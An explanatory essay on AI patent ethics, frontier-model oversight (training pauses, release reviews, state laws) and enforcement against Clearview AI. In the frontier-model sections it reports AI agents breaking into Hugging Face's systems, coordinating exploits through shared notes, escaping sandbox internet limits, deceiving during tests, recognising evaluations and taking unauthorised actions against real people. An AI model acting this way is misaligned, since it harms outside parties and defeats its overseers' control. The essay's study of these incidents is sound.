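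The inventor could avoid most of this by claiming less. A faster program for collecting images and a more accurate way of matching two faces both have many lawful uses. Each could receive a patent without any mention of scraping, and a company could then use them together to build the prohibited database. Chinese examiners might have more grounds to object, because section 6.1.1 covers data collection. Xu advises applicants to state that they built a database themselves or had its owner's permission, so that examiners do not treat the data as illegally scraped.

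### The mattress claim in three patent offices

The mattress system is a useful comparison because CNIPA has published both a complete claim and its conclusion about it. Neither the EPO nor the USPTO has ruled on this claim, so the results given for them here are inferred from their general rules.

A European examiner would begin with the invention's commercial exploitation, in which shops identify customers to sell them mattresses. None of the ten prohibited practices clearly covers this. The ban on real-time identification applies to law enforcement, and the ban on inferring emotions applies to workplaces and education. European data protection law would probably require the customer's explicit consent, but breaking that law would not be enough to refuse the patent, and the system would have an acceptable use in shops that asked for consent. The public might find the system creepy but would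 hardly consider it abhorrent. The moral objection would probably fail, but the claim might well be refused anyway because working out what customers want is a business problem and European patents require a technical invention.

An American examiner would not consider whether the invention is moral, because under *Juicy Whip* that question belongs to other agencies. The obstacle would be the rule against patenting abstract ideas. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Patent Law* (2026) describes the test, which the Supreme Court developed in the 2010s. The examiner first asks whether the claim is directed to an abstract idea, such as a mathematical formula or a mental process. If it is, the claim must add an "inventive concept", and carrying out the idea on an ordinary computer does not count as one.

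Two examples in the USPTO's guidance are relevant to the mattress system. A general method of using a neural network to find anomalies in data is not eligible for a patent. A particular method of separating the voices in a recording and recombining them without the unwanted ones is eligible, because it applies the mathematics to a technical problem. The mattress system uses standard techniques to identify people, analyses what they like and reports the result. It looks much more like the anomaly search, so the examiner would probably reject the application.

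| Patent office | Question that matters most | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Does the data collection break privacy law? | Refused | CNIPA's official example |
| Europe | Would selling or using the system breach ordre public or morality? | Probably no moral bar, but perhaps no technical invention | Inference |
| United States | Is the claim directed to an abstract idea? | Probably rejected | Inference |

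All three offices might therefore refuse the claim, but the company would respond to each refusal differently. In China it would add a consent step, while in the United States it would add a technical improvement, such as better face recognition in poor light or at an angle. That improvement would make the patent easier to get by making the surveillance more effective, and customers would still not know they were being watched.

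The car might be harder to patent in Europe than the mattress system. A board of appeal has held that no benefit can outweigh an offence to human dignity, and using age or gender to choose whom to hit could be such an offence. This is also an inference, and an applicant could probably avoid the objection by removing age and gender from the inputs.

### Publication and the Uyghur-recognition patents

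Wernick finds that the European tests would bar patents on very little surveillance technology. Its makers usually develop it in the name of security, so examiners are unlikely to see it as a threat to ordre public, even if a government could use it against dissidents. Detecting ethnicity is not immoral in itself either, because a system may need to do so to work accurately. Wernick would have examiners consider refusal in blatant cases, such as a policing system or weapon that deliberately singles out an ethnic group. The justification would be human dignity and Europe's history, including the Holocaust.

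Beyond those cases, Wernick opposes a wider exclusion because it would push developers to keep more of their work as trade secrets. Surveillance is already hard to scrutinise because the equipment is often difficult to notice and even an expert may be unable to explain why an AI model flagged someone. Published patents can help, and Wernick describes how Andrew Iliadis and Amelia Acker used statistical text analysis on the patents of Palantir, an American data company, to work out how its surveillance platform operates. Another group applied a similar method to Chinese patents on "smart cities" and found that many of the themes involved policing.

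Wernick acknowledges that these studies are limited because a company may never build what it patents. A patent is evidence that a company has thought about a technology, but not that the police are using it.

The Chinese patents on recognising Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, are the best available test of the argument. IPVM, a surveillance industry research firm, described several patents that explicitly distinguished Uyghurs from other ethnic groups, and the BBC reported on one belonging to Huawei in January 2021. After the publicity, the owners amended one patent and withdrew two. Outsiders could not have quoted the companies' own words about ethnicity if the companies had kept them private.

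But the episode shows only that publication can lead to pressure. It does not support Wernick's other claim, that refusals lead to secrecy, because no patent office is known to have refused these inventions. People could also find out about the technology without a patent. In December 2020, the *Washington Post* had already reported on a document showing that Huawei had tested software that could recognise Uyghurs and alert the police.

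The Uyghur patents are also blatant enough that Wernick would let examiners refuse them. Refusals would probably have come too late to keep the patents secret, but might have led other companies to stop filing similar ones, or to stop mentioning ethnicity. Public exposure has probably had the same effect. After seeing Huawei embarrassed, a company can write "facial attributes" instead of "Uyghur" and claim much the same camera. An amended patent may also differ from the original in little more than its wording.

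Another drawback of withdrawing a patent is that the published description remains available, and more companies can then offer the software if a police force still wants it.

China's Article 5 already barred immoral inventions when these companies applied, but the patents changed because of publicity. Section 6.1.1 gives examiners a clearer reason to object, because an ethnic label is part of an invention's label management. They probably would not use it against a police system. The privacy law behind the mattress example permits identification equipment that public safety requires, and the Chinese authorities describe their surveillance of Uyghurs as a security measure. The patent office and the police belong to the same state, so moral screening is likely to be weakest for inventions the state buys.

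An examiner might have more success with an ordinary patent test, the requirement of inventiveness. Another example in China's new guidelines concerns a method of counting ships in photographs. An earlier document had described the same steps for counting fruit on a tree, and CNIPA concludes that applying an unchanged training method to ships is not inventive. By the same reasoning, a company that retrains a standard face classifier to pick out Uyghurs may fail the test. Wernick similarly suggests using it against systems built on bad science. An examiner could refuse such applications without making a moral judgement, but a company with a real technical improvement would pass.

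Publishing patents would be more useful if someone were responsible for reading them. Wernick suggests that patent offices alert the authorities that oversee AI. This builds on a proposal by Tade Spranger, a legal scholar writing about brain technology, that offices notify human rights agencies when an application raises moral concerns but is not refused because it also has harmless uses. Examiners would only have to notice a danger, which is easier than deciding whether it justifies a refusal.

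### Frontier models

The mattress and car claims were fairly easy to judge because each described one product with one use. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given time, can write a cover letter, translate a contract or help someone break into a computer. A developer who applies for a patent will usually claim a technique used in such a model, for example a cheaper way to train it. The application can truthfully mention translation and leave out hacking. The developer may not know what the model will be able to do, because some abilities become apparent only after training.

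A technique with so many acceptable uses would pass easily under the European approach. China's section 6.1.1 reaches further, since an examiner could object to illegally collected training data. That objection would address a privacy or copyright problem, but not the danger that a lawfully trained model might help someone make a weapon.

The American experience since 2014 gives a rough indication of what would happen if patents on AI became harder to get. That year, in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank*, the Supreme Court held that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer did not make it patentable. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Court's test has left fewer inventions patentable in fields such as software, and that some stakeholders told the USPTO that many AI inventions were at risk. Developers still built far more capable models over the following decade, which suggests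 that the hope of a patent was not the main reason for investing in them. This does not prove that refusals have no effect, because many AI inventions remained patentable and developers might have moved faster with stronger patents.

Developers can protect that investment without a patent by selling access over the internet while keeping the model, its training data and its training method on their own computers. A rival who learned the method would still need the data, skilled engineers and enough computing power to use it, which can cost billions of dollars. Unlike in the earlier example of the surveillance tool, refusing a patent would let in few copiers and take little income from the developer.

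Patent examination is also too slow. Suppose a developer applies for a patent on a training method in January 2027, releases a model that uses it in March, and replaces its best model every six months. The patent office publishes the application in July 2028, after two replacements. If an examiner refuses the patent in April 2029, after four replacements, the developer might no longer use the method, and millions of people would already have used the original model.

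Overall figures on AI patenting are a poor guide to how much the leading laboratories patent. The USPTO found that applications involving AI doubled between 2002 and 2018, but that count covers every industry and ends before the current generation of chatbots. The laboratories hold some important patents. Google received an American patent on the transformer in 2019, and its rivals have built their models on transformers ever since.

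Anthropic, Meta and other members of the SAIL patent-sharing licence have already agreed to limits on using their patents against others, as has OpenAI. These companies would therefore lose little if a patent office refused them a patent on moral grounds.

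## Controls on AI before training or release

Leading AI laboratories would lose little if they were refused a patent, so anyone who wants to stop a dangerous model early has to control the model itself. An authority could forbid its training, halt training if tests go badly, or keep the finished model off the market. A conference could reject the research behind it. In the United States, companies still make most decisions about training and release themselves.

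### Permission to train

Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips and weeks or months, so an authority has a chance to stop it before the model exists. No American law requires a developer to get permission before training. Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 would give the federal government a say.

The milder proposal comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants developers to slow down. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) summarises the legislation he has in mind. A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using a new one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for dangers involving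 biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. Evaluators with roughly an employee's access would work inside each company.

The government could block training, internal use or release if a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public. It would have to follow a set procedure to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". This power looks more like a veto than a licence, since a company could apparently start training unless the government stepped in.

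Amodei also wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. One version is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model may help develop its successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training each model. If a developer finishes a new model every six months, a 14-day wait takes up about 8% of that time and a 90-day wait about half. The company could still sell the model during the wait.

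Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their September 2026 bill, describes a ban on any AI system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The ban also covers systems that could plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity". Development of advanced AI would pause until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

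According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with a "precursor" trait, defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors have said that today's models can already do both, so by their own account the bill would outlaw existing products.

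Congress's patent exclusion for atomic weapons does not apply if an invention has even one harmless use. The precursor list is stricter, because a single dangerous trait disqualifies a system no matter how many harmless uses it has. For example, a model that writes good software can hardly avoid speeding up AI research, because much of that research consists of writing software.

Neither proposal is law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor whom Stanton quotes, expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation. Casar has suggested starting with a "skinny bill" that targets only recursive self-improvement.

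The best argument for controlling training is that refusing permission to train a model prevents everything that comes later. A model that is never trained cannot be stolen or do damage while still in the laboratory. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) relays an account from OpenAI's security researchers, in which agents that were struggling with their assigned security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, and eventually shared partial exploits and divided up the work. The tests involved an unreleased model, so a review before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

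Deciding whether to allow an AI model before it is trained is difficult mainly because there is no model to test. The regulator has to rely on indirect evidence, such as the planned computing power, tests of the previous model and the developer's safeguards. This is close to a pure case of Collingridge's dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before its effects are known. A lenient regulator would approve some dangerous training runs, while a cautious one would refuse many harmless runs and never learn which refusals were mistakes, because those models would not exist. A government could avoid part of the problem by letting training begin and checking the model as it develops.

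### Tests during development

For now, developers decide what to do when a model in training raises concerns. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

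OpenAI paused some training in the summer of 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when the company announced the pause on 18 August.

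OpenAI used its two-week pause in AI training to isolate its research systems more strictly from the internet and to extend its automated monitoring. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that, under the new rules, staff should receive an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run.

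These measures did not prevent another escape. In September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Later that month it announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but somebody must first notice the problem.

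The pauses show that a leading developer will interrupt valuable work for safety reasons. But both came after agents had reached outside systems, although the evidence about Astra contributed to the first. Each lasted only about two weeks. The company's own staff chose when to stop and restart, and because the company was losing money and time, they had a reason to stop late and restart early.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI acknowledges that making these as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings surprises.

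The federal government has encouraged such checks without requiring them. On 29 September 2026, executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new legal requirements, although President Trump called it morally binding.

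### Review before release

Reviewers can learn much more once a model is finished. The US Commerce Department signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In August, several large developers agreed to a broader federal framework, which the government has not published. Nolan reports that a developer may submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, and the tests used to make that decision may be classified.

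Because developers submit models voluntarily, a bad result does not legally stop a release. The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This is a serious gap because review before release matters most for these models. A developer can withdraw a model from its own online service, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

Companies have sometimes held models back themselves. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 28 September 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's finding that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. In November, OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored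 about the same as the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The decision therefore seems to have kept a worse model from the public and delayed the release by about a month. It is better evidence for screening than the training pauses, because test results prompted it.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic limited access to selected organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool, and said it did not plan to make this version generally available.

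Later work supported Anthropic's caution. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the discovery prevented harm. The same ability could do great damage if a criminal used it to attack a system already in use.

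Limited access resembles an ethical licence but is easier to enforce, because customers use the model through online services that can revoke their access. However, Anthropic's own staff can still use the model, since the limits apply only to customers.

### Acceptance for publication

Researchers who want to publish a method may face an ethics review. At NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, technical reviewers can flag a submission that raises ethical concerns. Ethics reviewers then comment on matters such as privacy, consent and possible misuse. The programme chairs decide and can ask for changes or reject the paper.

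These reviewers see a finished experiment, so they do not have to guess what the researchers did. But rejection comes after the work is done and stops only its publication at the conference. The researchers can still post the paper online, and often already have. A company that keeps its training methods secret never has to submit them. The review probably does more good by being predictable, because researchers who expect questions about consent have a reason to obtain it before they collect data.

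### What three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the laws' main requirements.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
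| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

None of these laws requires developers to get approval before training or releasing a model. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in 2025, would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That rule was the closest any of the three laws came to screening, but later amendments removed it.

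SB 53 can still affect a release indirectly, because developers must follow the frameworks they publish. If a company promises not to release a model above a certain level of risk and releases one anyway, California can fine it up to $1 million. But the company writes its own framework and can change it by publishing the new version with its reasons. A developer with a lax framework could release a dangerous model and still comply with SB 53.

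The laws also contain little about training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, covers models the company has released, but it covers internal use only where a model might get around human oversight. An annual audit in Illinois will examine the company more closely, but a developer that replaces its best model every six months could release two between audits. Incident reports come even later, although they may help a regulator prevent the next incident.

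### Arguments over early control

Many of a frontier model's dangerous abilities are also useful. The skill that let Mythos Preview find the weakness in HAWK would help attackers and defenders equally, so a ban on the skill would deny it to both. Limited access avoids this by restricting who can use a model instead of what the model can do. Amodei's waiting period restricts particular uses, since a company could sell a model to hospitals while it waited to use the model in its own research. The precursor list does not distinguish between users or uses. Its supporters could reply that a model capable of taking control from humans is too dangerous in anyone's hands, and that a ban on particular uses works only if people can still control the model.

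Tests can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. A tester who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, it will do the dangerous thing about 100 times a day. The tester would need to run about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

More tests will not help if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than earlier models did. A failed test is still informative, as it was for GPT-6.1 Astra, so tests are better grounds for refusing a release than for declaring a model safe.

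Testing can also cause harm. Nolan reports that during cybersecurity evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off some safety filters. Keeping test systems offline would prevent most such accidents but make the tests less like real use.

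A company or country that stops AI development alone faces rivals that may continue. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A month later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the whole industry to slow its progress. Amodei wants the rules to bind every company, arguing that a single company's defection could put the public at risk. By November, Anthropic had postponed training its next model until January to improve its security and alignment, Stanton reports, though nothing shows that OpenAI's pause was the reason.

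A national law cannot bind developers abroad. If American companies were six months ahead of Chinese ones and paused for three months, they could lose half their lead. Amodei would protect the lead by blocking chip exports to China, cutting off its remote access to data centres, and guarding American models against theft. Sanders and Casar would combine export controls with international agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere. An agreement would remove the incentive to race if each country could verify that the others were complying. Export controls require less trust, but at best they slow rivals down.

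Early controls may also protect the leading companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company leads the race it wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. Amodei's November plan would partly address this by giving the final decision to the government. But large companies can influence a government, especially in private. Nolan reports that only a handful of companies attended the briefing on the federal framework, and that smaller laboratories fear customers will prefer "government-approved" models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

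Publishing the criteria would make favouritism easier to detect. Representative Lori Trahan, who sponsors another bill, the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to run the reviews in public. Exempting small companies would help them compete, and the RAISE Act applies these duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a well-funded start-up could train a powerful model before selling anything.

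## Regulating AI after it is in use

Even if a start-up has too little revenue to fall under New York's RAISE Act, people injured by its product can sue it, and a regulator can fine it, order it to delete data or ban a particular use of the product. Each remedy follows harm or a complaint and is supposed to lead to safer behaviour, but the process can fail at many points.

### From a complaint to safer behaviour

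Suppose a shop's face-recognition software mistakes a customer for a known thief, and the police arrest the customer. To get compensation, the customer has to find out that software caused the arrest, identify the company that made it and usually prove that the company was careless. Damages help this customer, but they prevent other arrests only if companies test their software more carefully to avoid paying them.

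Fines work like lawsuits, except that a regulator investigates and nobody has to prove a personal loss. They suit cases where a company does a little harm to each of millions of people, few of whom would find a lawsuit worthwhile. A removal order makes a company delete harmful material, such as photographs it had no right to collect. A ban on use can also apply to customers, so a regulator who cannot reach the software company may still be able to stop a shop from using its software.

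These threats deter companies less if they expect to escape them. A company that faces a €20 million fine but sees only a 5% chance of paying it has an expected cost of €1 million. If breaking the rule earns it €3 million, the fine is unlikely to deter it.

### Shavell's four conditions

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared lawsuits after an accident with safety rules set in advance. He argued that the better method depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer could escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to run.

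A company often understands its own product better than regulators do. In those cases, liability works well because the company can choose the cheapest effective precaution without waiting for instructions. Regulators may know more when a danger shows up only in data from many companies or in research that no single company would pay for.

Liability works badly when the harm could exceed everything the company owns, when victims don't know who hurt them, when the damage appears years later, or when each victim loses too little to sue. But it costs less to administer than inspection, because courts get involved only after something has gone wrong, while inspectors also have to check companies that would never have hurt anyone.

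Suppose a firm has $10 million, and its product has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million. But the firm cannot pay more than it has, so its expected liability is at most 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. If victims had a one-in-four chance of suing successfully, that maximum would fall to $25,000.

If the firm bought a $2 million safeguard that removed the danger completely, society would be $8 million better off on average. But the firm would have no financial reason to buy it, because it would save at most $100,000 in liability. Raising the damages to $5 billion would not change this, because the firm would already lose everything at $1 billion.

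A safety rule can succeed here because a regulator can punish a firm for a missing safeguard before an accident happens. If an inspector has a 50% chance of noticing that the safeguard is missing and can fine the firm $5 million, the expected fine is $2.5 million, which is more than the safeguard costs. Compulsory insurance could have a similar effect, because an insurer that covered the full $1 billion would charge at least $10 million, but could charge far less if it had checked that the safeguard was in place.

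Regulators can require a safeguard only if they know it exists, and requiring the wrong one wastes the firm's money. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell concludes that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally best. Regulation falls short because regulators lack perfect information, and liability falls short because injurers may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

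AI can meet one of these conditions for liability but not another. A developer usually knows far more about its model than a regulator does, which favours liability, but a small developer could cause much more harm than it could pay for.

### Clearview's faces and its patent

Clearview AI, an American face-search company, is a good test of these remedies because governments and private litigants have tried almost all of them against it. Its software searches public websites for photographs of faces, turns each face into numbers describing its geometry, and stores the result. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back similar faces, with links to the pages where they appeared. As Judge Hamilton (2026) explains in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, a search can reveal someone's relationships, politics and religion as well as their name.

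Few of the people in Clearview's database could have complained at the start, because they didn't know it existed. The *New York Times* exposed the company in January 2020. According to BuzzFeed News, Clearview had most of the technology from 2019 and had provided it to more than 2,200 police forces, companies and individuals.

Clearview applied for its patent in August 2020, three months after telling a federal court that it would avoid customers outside government. Yet the application suggested using the software to look into a date or a business contact, and to identify homeless people or drug users. David Stein, a patent lawyer, told BuzzFeed News that the intended use was "totally irrelevant to the patent system".

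The USPTO granted the patent in early 2022. In its announcement, Clearview AI said it received the patent because it combined gathering pictures from the public internet with matching faces. France's data protection authority had ruled in December 2021 that this practice was illegal. The company's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, called the patent "a clear acknowledgement" of its innovation. Supporters of moral screening worry about this kind of official approval.

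Refusing the patent would have denied Ton-That this boast but probably would not have stopped the service. The company was already selling it without a patent, and one researcher told BuzzFeed News that the patent claims described code already available in public repositories. A rival could more easily copy the code than rebuild a collection of billions of labelled faces.

### American lawsuits against Clearview

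Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act is an unusually strong law on biometric data, the measurements that identify a person's face or body. People can claim $1,000 from a company for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, and a court can order the company to stop.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under this law and settled in May 2022. The settlement permanently barred Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complied with the Illinois law, and required it to let Illinois residents opt out. Hamilton writes that since then, if not earlier, Clearview's only customers have been federal and state agencies and their contractors. Its previous customers included the department store Macy's.

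This was a real change, and it began before any final ruling. In 2020, in response to a separate lawsuit, Clearview had already said it was cancelling the accounts of customers outside government. Giving up shops and banks still left it with government, its main market. The settlement did not help people who object to police or immigration officers searching for their faces.

Victims who sought money did much worse. If just one million Illinois residents had each won the minimum $1,000, Clearview would have owed $1 billion, more than four times its estimated value of $225 million in January 2024. The mediator in a group of class actions, a retired judge, attested that the company could not pay even a judgment in the tens of millions of dollars. Clearview had the same problem as the firm with $10 million, except that the harm had already happened.

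The lawyers therefore negotiated a settlement under which the people in the database would have received the equivalent of a 23% stake in Clearview, worth about $51.75 million, if the company was sold or listed on the stock market. A court-appointed official could instead have sold the stake or demanded 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval. Two class members objected that the settlement tied their compensation to the growth of the business that had invaded their privacy.

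Hamilton's court did not consider that arrangement unfair in itself, because the alternative was a substantial risk of bankruptcy that might leave the victims with nothing. But in July 2026 it set the settlement aside, and the victims were negotiating again six years after the first lawsuits. The court's reason was that some victims would have received much less than others without having had separate representation in the negotiations. Residents of Illinois would have received ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else, the group without separate representation, one.

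The litigation did put pressure on Clearview in other ways. Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years* quotes a court memo saying that investment and government contracts had "dried up during the litigation". Clearview later won government contracts again. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology* lists a $9.2 million contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement in September 2025 and, in an entry from February 2026, a $225,000 contract with the border agency. The US Army renewed a contract the same month, according to Biometric Update.

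### European fines that nobody collected

In May 2021, privacy groups filed coordinated complaints against Clearview in five European countries. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* lists the results. The Dutch authority imposed the largest fine, which the Library of Congress' *Netherlands* (2024) dates to May 2024.

| Country | Ruling | Fine |
|---|---|---:|
| France | Illegal in December 2021; delete the data within two months | €20 million in 2022, then €5.2 million in 2023 |
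| Italy | Illegal in February 2022; delete Italians' data | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | Illegal in May 2022; delete UK residents' data | £7.55 million |
| Greece | Illegal in July 2022; delete the data and stop collecting it | €20 million |
| Austria | Illegal in May 2023, but no general ban | None |
| Netherlands | Illegal in May 2024; stop the violations | €30.5 million |

The fines in euros add up to €95.7 million. The Dutch authority also threatened further penalties of up to €5.1 million if Clearview ignored its order, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million and may impose penalties*.

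Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), a joint investigation with the Italian newsroom IrpiMedia, found that Clearview had not paid a single euro in fines by April 2025. The company apparently had not deleted its European data either. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* (2025) reports that Italians' data was still on its servers. Clearview's database grew from more than 10 billion images in early 2022 to more than 50 billion in September 2025 and more than 60 billion by February 2026.

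The European regulators had evidence, a strict law and the power to impose large fines, but Clearview had no offices or assets in the European Union for them to seize. No treaty requires American courts to enforce such fines. Greece tried to deliver its decision through its consulate in New York, which reported in September 2024 that no company representative had come to collect it. A Greek official told Solomon that the authority had never expected to receive the money and had chosen the maximum fine to "name and shame" the company.

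Clearview argues that European law does not apply to it because it has no business or customers in the EU. Tech Monitor reports that the company called the Dutch decision "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable". So far it has been right that the decision is unenforceable, but it did not object to the decision and so lost its chance to appeal.

The deletion orders also raised a technical problem. Ton-That argued that nobody can tell from a public photograph whether a person lives in France, so Clearview could not identify French residents' data to delete. The company did tell Hamburg's data protection authority that it had deleted certain data, which suggests that it can act on at least some individual complaints, although finding everyone in a country is harder. If Clearview cannot tell which faces it may lawfully keep, it could stop collecting faces, but it has not done so.

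The European rulings have probably restricted Clearview's service inside Europe. The Dutch authority warned that Dutch organisations using it would risk heavy penalties, and regulators can fine a police force in Amsterdam much more easily than a company in New York. People in the EU can apparently reach the service only by disguising their location. These restrictions protect Europeans from searches by their own police, but not by American agencies. Clearview similarly stopped operating in Canada when regulators there began an investigation.

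Regulators and campaigners have since turned to the people who run the company. The Dutch authority began investigating whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint that could expose executives to jail, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). Personal liability avoids one of the problems Shavell identified, because a director can be jailed even if the company is bankrupt and cannot pay a fine. Authorities would still have to detain the director, who might avoid arrest just by staying out of Europe.

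### Four years of argument over British jurisdiction

Clearview ignored much of the process in the EU but challenged the British fine in court. In October 2023 a tribunal quashed the fine, finding that the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, had no jurisdiction. The regulator appealed and won on most of its grounds in October 2025.

Williams, Church and Butler (2025) held in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* that British data protection law can cover a foreign company that monitors the behaviour of people in the UK. They read "behavioural monitoring" broadly, so that it can include automatically collecting and sorting personal data for later use, even if no human is watching. The law also covers a company whose work relates to monitoring by its customers. Serving foreign police forces did not put Clearview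 outside the law.

Clearview took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it over three days in October 2026. More than four years after the fine, the courts were still deciding whether the regulator had been allowed to impose it. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes three disputes: whether Clearview itself monitors people, whether its work relates to its clients' monitoring, and whether serving foreign governments exempts it. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Even if the regulator wins, the case goes back to the first tribunal to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the penalty was justified.

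Clearview seems more worried about a deletion order than about the £7.5 million fine. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports the company's argument that such an order could end its business. If Clearview cannot separate British faces from the rest, it might have to delete far more than the British ones to comply. A deletion order can therefore be a much stronger remedy than a fine, if someone can enforce it.

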